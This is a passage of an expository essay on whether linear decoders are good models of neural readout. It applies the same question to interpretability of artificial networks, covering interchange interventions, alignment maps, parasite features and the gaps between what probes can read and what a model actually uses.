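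Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that their training failed to find. Their network also had to reproduce spike timing to the millisecond, whereas a linear decoder of IT usually works with spike counts over 50 milliseconds or more. Much of the complexity could average out over such a window.

The neuron also cannot learn everything that a seven-layer network can. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that learning changes the strengths of synapses, which correspond only to the first layer of the fitted network. The other layers describe the fixed physics of the cell. The idea that a neuron could use this depth, for instance to recognise handwritten digits, remains a hypothesis.

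### Input like that in a living brain

The strongest evidence for something close to a linear reader comes from *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues, 2018). Slice experiments usually activate a few synapses on an otherwise quiet neuron, but in a living brain hundreds are active at once. Nobody could record all of a neuron's inputs together with its output in a living animal, so the researchers simulated a pyramidal neuron from mouse visual cortex. They adjusted its input until the dendritic voltage behaved as it does in recordings from live mice.

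The simulated cell had more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses. Excitatory synapses with related activity lay close together on the dendrites, an arrangement that should favour local spikes. The researchers then removed the mechanism that generates spikes at the cell body and tried to predict the remaining voltage there:

| Model of the neuron | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| One weighted sum, with or without a final nonlinear curve | About 90% |
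| 23 branch units in 6 layers | 91.5% |

With other patterns of input, some of them unrealistic, linear models still explained at least 80%, and extra layers added no more than 2 percentage points. Results for two other cell types were similar. A single sum explained 95% for a small cell from the cerebellum and more than 90% for a cell from the hippocampus, though a second layer raised the hippocampal figure above 95%.

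The slice experiments can still be right, and dendritic spikes can still have an effect. Ujfalussy and colleagues compared simulated neurons that differed only in the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors. When they activated a few neighbouring synapses, one neuron responded with more than the sum, another with about the sum and a third with less. With hundreds of fluctuating inputs, the voltages of all three were nearly the same apart from a constant offset. In that condition, NMDA receptors mainly made the effect of each excitatory input larger and longer-lasting, which changed the weights in the sum more than its form.

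The 90% figure is for voltage, however, and neurons signal to each other mainly with spikes. The simulated cell fired only once or twice a second even for its preferred stimulus, so its output depended on rare, large rises in voltage. The extra branch units improved the prediction of these rises, although they barely changed the overall score.

A little algebra shows how much a neuron could do with the remaining 10%. Write two inputs as x and y, each +1 when active and −1 when silent, with all four combinations equally common. Any response to them has the form

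V = ax + by + cxy + constant

The terms ax and by are linear, and cxy is the interaction. A threshold on V can compute exclusive-or only if c is larger in size than both a and b. The interaction must then account for more than a third of the variance,

c² / (a² + b² + c²) > 1/3

so a neuron with only these two inputs and a 90% linear response could not do it. But a neuron with hundreds of inputs could have a strong interaction between two of them that makes up a tiny part of the total variance. The simulations by Ujfalussy and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum is a good description of typical responses, and they leave room for important exceptions. They also modelled mouse cells, without the shrinking calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in people. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* states that the corresponding rat neurons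 lack these spikes, but Larkum cautions that researchers know almost nothing about such dendrites in other species.

### Too many inputs and the wrong signs

Although a neuron may do more than a linear decoder, it is also more constrained in its inputs and weights. A decoder can use every recorded cell and give each one any positive or negative weight, whereas a neuron receives input only from cells that connect to it, and most cells either excite or inhibit all their targets. Long-range connections between cortical areas come mostly from excitatory cells.

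In the earlier two-neuron example, the decoder separated cats from dogs by subtracting neuron 2's rate from neuron 1's. A reader with only excitatory connections could not do this subtraction. One cat trial had rates of 12 and 3 spikes per second, and one dog trial had rates of 22 and 17. Both rates are higher in the dog trial, so any sum with positive weights is higher too. With any choice of positive weights, the reader classifies at most four of the six trials correctly.

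Inhibitory cells near the reader can supply the missing minus sign, and they don't need to be selective. Suppose one inhibitory cell adds up both neurons' rates. The reader can excite itself with twice neuron 1's rate and subtract the inhibitory cell's output:

2r₁ − (r₁ + r₂) = r₁ − r₂

The same method works for any number of neurons and any set of weights. Adding a large enough constant to every weight makes them all positive, and inhibition proportional to the population's total activity cancels the constant's effect. Excitatory projections therefore don't rule out negative weights but make them harder to implement, because the signal takes an extra step through the inhibitory cell and the reader has to balance two large quantities. If the inhibition in this example were 10% too weak, two of the three dogs would fall on the cats' side of the threshold.

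The limit on the number of inputs is harder to avoid. Majaj and colleagues estimated that a linear decoder would need about 60,000 IT neurons to match people's accuracy. A cortical neuron has thousands of inputs, so probably no single neuron could compute the decoder's weighted sum. Many neurons could each compute part of it and pass their results to another neuron, but the readout would then no longer be one simple step.

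How much a reader loses with fewer inputs depends on how the population distributes the information. In the earlier orientation example, a reader connected to 2,000 neurons instead of 20,000 would have a threshold of 50/√2,000, or about 1.1 degrees, instead of 0.35.

The loss is much larger if few neurons carry the information. Suppose a reader receives input from 5,000 neurons chosen at random out of 10 million. If a million of them carry a variable, about 500 of the reader's inputs will be informative. If only 1,000 carry it, the reader has a 61% chance of receiving no informative input. An experimenter who happened to record the informative cells could decode the variable easily in both cases. But real connections aren't random, and learning or development might connect the reader to the informative cells.

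Baker and colleagues point out that mathematically rotating the cloud of population responses, so that each new axis mixes many neurons, doesn't change how well an unrestricted linear decoder performs, but it might make a variable harder for a neuron with few connections to read. Such a neuron could read the variable from a single cell before the rotation and need thousands of inputs afterwards. The two codes are equally explicit by the usual linear test, but the second is less explicit for that neuron.

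### Other kinds of reader

An experimenter can build these restrictions into the decoder, for example by forbidding negative weights or allowing only a certain number of nonzero ones. Cover's result gives an idea of how much the restrictions matter. Suppose the responses are random and expressed as differences from each neuron's average. Requiring a neuron's weight to be positive is the same as adding one more point for the decoder to classify, a point that lies on that neuron's axis and has the label +1. With P responses and N neurons, the decoder has to classify P + N points. It succeeds for half of the labellings when

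P + N = 2N

P = N

Fixing the signs of the weights therefore halves the capacity, from two responses per neuron to one.

More powerful readers can separate more random responses. A quadratic reader, such as the decoder that Pagan and colleagues used on IT, also assigns weights to squares and products of firing rates. For 1,000 neurons, a full quadratic reader has 501,500 weights. It could separate hundreds of thousands of random responses, and an experimenter would need an enormous amount of data to fit it.

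Dendrites offer some biological justification for including products of inputs, since two inputs on the same branch can have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. But this justifies only the products of inputs that share a branch. If a neuron's 1,000 inputs were spread evenly over 40 branches, only 12,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs (2.4%) would. A plausible quadratic reader would therefore omit most of the products, but the experimenter wouldn't know which ones.

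Mignacco, Chou and Chung (2024), in *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information*, analyse a reader that remains linear within each context but changes its weights between contexts. K flat boundaries divide the space of population responses into as many as 2^K regions, and each region has its own list of weights:

f(r) = Σ_c g_c(r) w_c·r

where g_c(r) is 1 if the response r lies in region c and 0 otherwise. In the earlier juice example, a context-gated reader could identify the picture from neurons 1 and 2, which no linear decoder can do. It needs only one boundary, between the two halves of the session. In the first half it takes the expectation of juice as a sign of picture A, and in the second half as a sign of picture C.

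For random single responses, the capacity of this reader simplifies to

P/N = 2/p

where p is the share of responses in the most crowded region. Two boundaries at right angles put a quarter of the responses in each region, so the capacity is 8 per neuron. If the directions that define the boundaries have a correlation of 0.5, the most crowded regions each hold a third of the responses and the capacity falls to 6. In general it can reach 2^(K+1). The table compares the limits for 1,000 recorded neurons, ignoring the small effect of an adjustable threshold:

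| Reader | Random responses it can separate |
|---|---|
| Linear, 100 fixed inputs, positive weights | 100 |
| Linear, 100 fixed inputs, free weights | 200 |
| Linear, all inputs, positive weights | 1,000 |
| Linear, all inputs, free weights | 2,000 |
| Context-gated, 3 boundaries at right angles | 16,000 |
| Full quadratic | About 1,003,000 |

The usual linear decoder is in the middle of this range. A real neuron might do better because of its dendrites or worse because of its wiring, and could well do better for some variables and worse for others. The numbers measure what each reader could do with ideal weights, not how easily a neuron would learn those weights.

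The brain may have a mechanism for context-gated readers. *A dendritic disinhibitory circuit mechanism for pathway-specific gating* models dendrites that need more excitation to reach a given voltage when inhibition is stronger. Inhibitory cells could then silence some branches in one context and others in another, which would switch the neuron's effective weights without altering any synapse. But some other part of the brain has to recognise the context and control those inhibitory cells. If an experimenter supplies the boundaries between contexts instead, we may credit the decoder with a computation that the animal's brain would still have to perform.

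## Choosing constraints for interpreting artificial networks

A decoder can perform a computation that the brain does not, and a similar problem arises in interpreting artificial networks. To test whether a trained network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers often use an alignment map to pair the network's internal states with the algorithm's variables. If the map is very flexible, it can carry out the algorithm by itself, so a good match is not evidence that the network does.

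### Any algorithm in any network

The standard test of such a pairing is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and lets the run continue. She then makes the matching swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

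Networks rarely keep a variable in units of its own, so the researcher usually makes the swap in new coordinates. If φ is the alignment map, h the state for the original input and h′ the state for the other input,

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some coordinates taken from φ(h′))

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) used gradient descent to find the φ for which the swaps work best, but considered only rotations of the state.

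Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty without some such restriction. Any algorithm for a task then passes it in any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
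- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, a state that is different for every input identifies the input. The map can therefore compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, and then produce a state that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice. In one task, a Pythia language model is given a text in which Ann and Bob found something and Bob gave it to someone, and the correct next word is "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, accuracy after swaps reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

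Finding a suitable map is harder than proving that one exists. The map did poorly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. In a different task, one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the network's states seemed to contain the information the algorithm needed.

Rotations gave more believable results. In the task with names, they came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the intuition.

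### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network whose every weight is known. It receives two pairs of numbers and decides whether they show the same relation, meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

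h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Write a for h₁ + h₂ and b for h₃ + h₄. The four units of the second layer compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output is

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

An output of zero means "same relation". The last two weights must be negative, as they are in the larger version of this network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). With weights of +0.99, two unequal pairs would wrongly give a positive output.

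| First pair | Second pair | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | a, b | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 3 | 0 | Same |
| 3, 5 | 1, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 3 | 0 | Same |
| 4, 4 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0.03 | Different |
| 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Same |

Equality isn't linearly readable from the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1, telling equal pairs from unequal ones is the exclusive-or problem. The first layer makes equality linearly readable, because a is zero when the two numbers are equal and positive otherwise.

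The difference h₁ − h₂ is just as easy to decode. It equals x₁ − x₂, so its sign shows which number is larger. But every unit in the second layer gives h₁ and h₂ the same weight, so only their sum affects that layer. Replacing (2, 0) with (0, 2) reverses the sign of the difference but changes nothing later in the network, as the top two rows show.

Swaps alone don't rule out an algorithm that includes the signed difference. An algorithm that computes x₁ − x₂ and then checks whether the result is zero would agree with the network after every swap of h₁ and h₂ together, but it contains a detail that has no effect. *Causal Abstraction* borrows an example of such a detail from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

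The sign is therefore a useful test case for the restrictions that researchers might place on a claim about a network's variables:

| Restriction on the variable | Would it reveal that the network ignores the sign? |
|---|---|
| It must be linearly decodable | No, because the sign is perfectly decodable |
| The next layer's weights must pass it on | Yes, because they cancel it |
| It must account for the network's errors | Only indirectly, because errors depend on the sizes of the differences and never on their signs |
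| Swapping it must change the answer | Yes with a rotation, but not with every linear map |
| It must hold for new inputs | No, because the sign is decodable for any pair of numbers |
| It must belong to particular units | No, because h₁ is active only when x₁ is larger and h₂ only when x₂ is larger |

### Linear maps

Before researchers used alignment maps, they argued about how powerful probes should be. Probes are decoders fitted to a network's internal states, and a complex one might simply memorise the answers. Researchers tried several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe could memorise or trading off its accuracy against its complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) brought lessons from neuroscience to the debate, citing Ritchie and colleagues' critique of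 decoding alongside machine-learning work on probes.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) makes a theoretical case for linear maps. It assumes that hidden features generate the data, that each feature matters for the task and that training reaches the best possible solution. Under these assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs represents the features up to a linear transformation. The paper illustrates this with a vision model whose responses to a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball add up to roughly its response to a picture of both. But the assumption that every feature matters excludes difficult cases, such as the sign in the equality network.

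Linear maps can also miss a variable that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's order of magnitude to store the symbol's place in the sequence. A linear map can't separate symbols stored this way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such nonlinear variable in a pretrained large language model.

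The more serious worry is that linear maps are too permissive, as comparisons between animals' brains had also suggested. In the equality network, a rotation can use h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ as coordinates, so that swapping the difference leaves the sum unchanged. Another invertible linear map uses h₁ − h₂ and h₂ as coordinates. In the top row of the first table, h₁ and h₂ are 2 and 0. Replacing their difference with the second row's value of −2 leaves h₂ at 0, so h₁ has to become −2. The output rises to 2.03 and the answer changes from "same" to "different". A researcher might conclude that the network uses the sign of the difference, but the answer changed only because the swap under this map also changed the sum. No input could have produced this state, since ReLU never gives a negative number.

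Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this can happen in large models, and that rotations are not immune. They imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the idle unit g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and that the number direction n is −0.5 for both, which produces "is". A positive n would produce "are". A rotation by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

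u = (g + n)/√2 and v = (g − n)/√2

If a researcher combines u from the sentence about the woman with v from the sentence about the man and converts back, the result is g = 0 and n = +0.5, so the verb changes to "are". Although the gender unit is connected to nothing, the swap makes the model appear to use gender to choose between singular and plural.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a pairing a parasite feature. One direction distinguishes the inputs, and an unrelated direction steers the output. They found a parasite feature for this nonsensical rule in a real Pythia model, without adding any units. Their map rotated the whole state and then applied an unrestricted invertible linear transformation to two of its coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

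They also examined a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in sums of two-digit numbers. If Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of these sums right, computes this variable separately, then swapping it should change the tens digit. For example, 27 + 64 should give 81 instead of 91 if the carry comes from 18 + 11. Earlier work had failed to find the variable with rotations. The slightly looser map produced the right changes, but three further results suggest that it had found a parasite:

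- The researchers moved the state to points all over the plane formed by the map's two coordinates. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other diagonal determined how the answer changed. With a genuine feature, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.
- They could link the same carry signal to changes of amounts other than 10, which addition never calls for.
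- Removing the plane from the model's state reduced its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points.

The removal result does not quite prove that the plane is unused, because the drop is larger than the spread among the random controls and language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model might also represent the carry nonlinearly, in a way the map could not find. But the swaps alone would have looked like good evidence that the model keeps the carry in this plane.

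### What the next layer receives

Neuroscientists restrict decoders to weighted sums partly because they seldom know how downstream neurons actually use the activity being decoded. In an artificial network, researchers have the next layer's weights, so they can work out which directions that layer cancels, as with the sign in the equality network, instead of guessing from a general resemblance between decoders and neurons.

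*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) explains why linear methods succeed in transformers, the design behind most language models, by considering the reader, the part of the network that uses a representation. Much of the communication inside a transformer passes through purely linear steps. Its output stage, for example, takes a weighted sum of the final state for every possible next word. The paper's theorem is that a feature such a step can extract must lie in the same set of directions in every context. This is close to true by definition, since the theorem covers only features that a linear step can decode, but it gives a reason for restricting decoders to linear ones. The argument doesn't apply to features extracted by a transformer's nonlinear blocks.

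To test what happens when the reader changes, they trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97 and gave it a nonlinear output stage. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20% (guessing would get about 1%). In some runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear reader can therefore work with a linear format but doesn't require one. Anyone who assumed linearity would have badly underestimated what this network's output stage could use.

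Even a linear readout may not use information that a linear probe can find. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) fits a linear probe to a language model's state and compares the probe's prediction with the Yes or No that the model's output layer produces in the same run. It reports that models can encode the direction of a cause without expressing it in their answers. The probe and the output layer both take weighted sums, so restricting decoders to linear maps doesn't distinguish between them.

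It would be too strict, however, to forbid any change along a direction that the next layer ignores. In the equality network, raising h₁ by 1 changes the state by

(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)

and the next layer cancels the second part. Under such a rule, nobody could intervene on a single unit of this network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe an earlier dispute over this very point, in which one side held that interventions through ignored directions are illusions and the other replied that a genuine feature may lie partly along them.

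The "next layer" is also less clearly defined in a transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers receive, so a variable that one layer does not use may still be used several layers later. A researcher would have to follow the variable through all the later layers.

In model stitching, a researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple trainable map, usually linear, and leaves all the other weights fixed. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use the states they receive. This is a stronger test of format than a probe, because the later layers come from a working network. But it doesn't show what the first network does with its own states. For example, a researcher could stitch the first layer of the equality network to a network that outputs which of two numbers is larger. The combination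 would work perfectly, even though the equality network's own later layers never use the sign.

### Errors and interventions

Comparing errors helped to rule out linear decoders of V4 as models of object recognition, and errors can be just as informative in a network. The equality network makes a mistake when one difference is more than 199 times the other. If the differences are 200 and 1, both pairs are unequal, but the output is

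199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01

and the answer is "different". Replacing the state for the second pair with that of a pair that differs by 2 corrects the mistake. According to the two-step algorithm this swap should have no effect, because the pair was unequal before and after. The error reveals that the network passes on the size of the difference, not just whether there is one. With inputs limited to 0 and 1, for which Geiger and colleagues make their claim, the mistake never occurs and the algorithm fits perfectly.

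Researchers can also check a map against the network's errors. If the network can't do a task but gives the algorithm's answers after swaps, the map must have supplied them. Sutter and colleagues saw this most clearly with nonlinear maps in random networks, but even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy. This check requires keeping the network's mistakes in the data. The parasite experiments used only inputs that the models handled correctly, which is reasonable for studying how the models succeed but rules out this check.

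Interventions can expose what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing that nothing later draws on. Several recent experiments found large gaps between what probes can read and what affects the output:

- *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activity into many separate features and ranks them in two ways, by how much a probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings overlap only weakly. Changing features that matter only to the probe alters the probe's reading and leaves the model's behaviour as it was.
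- *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read many task variables from both of the network's internal states. Removing the directions that the probes had found did about as much damage as removing random ones, while interventions on a whole state had much stronger effects.
- In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe with access to the full state succeeded at every layer of the model Chameleon-7B. A probe limited to one direction narrowed this down to roughly the first 16 layers. Intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, which neither probe had singled out.

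The Sudoku result is the weakest of these, because the network may store the same variable along many directions. Such redundancy also complicated the dispute over silencing LIP in monkeys, but network researchers are much better placed to deal with it than the neuroscientists were. They know exactly which units they have changed, can repeat the same run as often as they like, and can remove further directions one at a time.

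Better access doesn't solve the problem of choosing a map, though. In the parasite experiments, the researchers had complete control over the network and the swaps had exactly the predicted effects. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore treat success under intervention as necessary but not sufficient for a good interpretation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes the same view. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is.

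### New inputs and individual units

Alignment maps, like the decoders of Bernardi and colleagues, need testing on new conditions, not just new examples of old ones. In the task with names, the nonlinear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but badly on sentences with new names. This suggests that they had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for word order. Parasite features are harder to detect this way. Those that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found worked on held-out inputs and would probably keep working wherever the two directions keep their roles.

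Geiger and colleagues want a more demanding kind of generalisation, in which the algorithm predicts what the system will do in situations beyond those used to find the map. They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she follows the two-step algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also manage a version with shapes and arrows. They cite a similar test of language models, in which researchers locate the variables for deciding whether a price lies between two numbers, then change the currency and use those variables to predict whether the model will still answer correctly. A parasite feature could easily fail such a test, because the model's success never depended on it.

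Restricting the map to individual units would exclude many parasites, because a map that can't mix units can't join two unrelated directions. But it would also exclude most of what researchers want to find. Geiger and his co-workers could match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of units in the network with weights set by hand, but in networks trained on the equality task they had to rotate the state first. Sutter and colleagues likewise got their worst results with unrotated units. Strict matching of single neurons had also done poorly at recognising the same brain area in different animals.

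Units still matter where a network processes them separately. ReLU acts on each unit by itself, so rotating the inputs to h₁ and h₂ before that step would change what the equality network computes. Rotating their outputs leaves the computation unchanged if the next layer's weights are rotated to match. How closely a map should preserve individual units therefore depends on where in the network the researcher applies it.

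### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

Researchers disagree about whether the definition of implementing an algorithm should include any of these restrictions. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to leave them out. Researchers can still use an unrestricted map to work out how to change the network so that it behaves as the algorithm predicts, and on Geiger and colleagues' view of causal explanation, that is what implementation requires. They see Sutter and colleagues' theorem as partly good news, because it guarantees that researchers can, in principle, control a network in terms of any algorithm for its task. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense explains it well. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, and most of the maps the theorem allows would be useless for that.

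*Causal Abstraction* also opposes building linearity into the theory. It treats the claim that a particular division of a network is useful as a hypothesis to test experimentally. Other philosophers would restrict what counts as implementation, for instance by requiring that mappings be natural in some sense or that the mapped states already count as representations on independent grounds. Sutter and colleagues more pragmatically advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity case by case.

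Geiger and colleagues provide a circuit that is a good test of their own view. It solves the equality task with one gate that checks whether the first pair is equal, but whose output goes nowhere, and another that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Comparing the two gates' outputs is always enough to determine whether the second pair is equal, so a suitable change of variables turns the circuit into the two-step algorithm. To make the circuit treat the first pair as equal under this description, a researcher has to fix the idle gate's output and rebuild the other gate so that it depends only on the second pair.

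Many people would say that this circuit doesn't follow the two-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this intuition but attribute it to our expectations about good explanations, not to a fact about implementation. But the two designs differ in practice, even without new inputs or further training. Removing the gate for the first pair would break a circuit that really worked in two steps but would not affect this one. Anyone repairing the circuit, or removing an unwanted ability from it, would need a notion of implementation that distinguishes the two designs. Limiting maps to linear ones would not be enough to distinguish them, because a rotation, which is linear, can mislead us in the same way about the language model with an idle gender unit.
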